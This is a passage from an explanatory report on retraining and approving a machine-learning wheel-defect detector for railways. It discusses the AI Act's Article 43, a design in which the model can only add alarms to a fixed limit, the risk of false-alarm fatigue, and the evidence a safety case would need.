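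Retraining the model and having it approved again keeps it closer to current traffic, but with a delay. Zeller and colleagues write that railways update safety-related software only at intervals of months or years, because each new assessment takes a long time. If a railway trains on one calendar year of data, spends the next year on the assessment and uses the model for a year, the newest data are a year old when the model enters service and two years old when it leaves. Trafikverket replaces about two detectors a year, so each version would probably also process data from some detectors that were not in its training data.

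Comparing the old and new models could shorten the assessment. If they disagree on only 30 of 20,000 axles in a month, inspecting those 30 shows which model is right more often. This does not reveal faults that both models miss, so the railway still needs the inspected wheels that it kept out of training. It also has to add new ones from time to time, because developers who check every version against the same wheels gradually fit the model to them.

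Another approach is to approve the limits of change in advance. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that continues to learn in service does not need a new assessment for changes that its provider planned and documented at the first one. A railway could similarly let the alarm threshold for each wagon type move within a stated range while the rest of the model stays frozen. But Article 43 does not apply to Section B products, and the clause for future railway acts refers only to the requirements in a different part of the Act, so railway regulators would have to adopt such a rule themselves.

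The option with the easiest safety argument lets the learned score add alarms but never cancel one from the fixed limit. Suppose the fixed limit alone finds 40% of dangerous wheels, and the model's errors are independent of it:

| Share of dangerous wheels the model finds | Alarm if either flags the wheel | Alarm only if both do |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 36% |
| 50% | 70% | 20% |
| 0% | 40% | 0% |

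If drift ruins the model, a railway that uses it only to add alarms falls back to the 40% detection rate it accepted before, while one that lets the model veto alarms finds nothing. In practice the limit and the model would tend to miss the same wheels, such as those with shallow flats, so the model would add less than the table suggests, though the first column could still never fall below 40%.

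This arrangement also makes frequent retraining easier to approve, because an update can make the model less useful but cannot remove the protection of the fixed limit. The remaining danger is too many alarms. If the threshold flags 0.1% of healthy axles, a site with 20,000 axles a month has about 20 false alarms. If the scores follow a bell curve and new brake blocks raised them all by one standard deviation, there would be about 370. Staff who receive that many would soon stop taking any alarm seriously, including those from the fixed limit. The railway could prevent this by passing on only the 20 highest scores each month and keeping the learned alarms separate from the fixed-limit alarms.

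A safety case for a detector used in this way would have to support a few claims, each with its own evidence:

- The score cannot delay, change or cancel an alarm from the fixed limit. Engineers can test this in the software, including what happens when the model crashes or receives no data.
- The number of extra alarms stays within what inspectors can handle. A period in shadow mode covering at least one winter would give a first figure, and monthly counts would show whether it still holds.
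- Staff keep making the inspections that they made before the model arrived. Workshop records can confirm this.

The last claim is the most likely to fail unnoticed, because it depends on budgets and habits rather than software. If the railway later wants to save money by inspecting fewer wheels, it would have to treat the model as a safety function from then on and produce the missed-fault rates it could omit under the easier argument.
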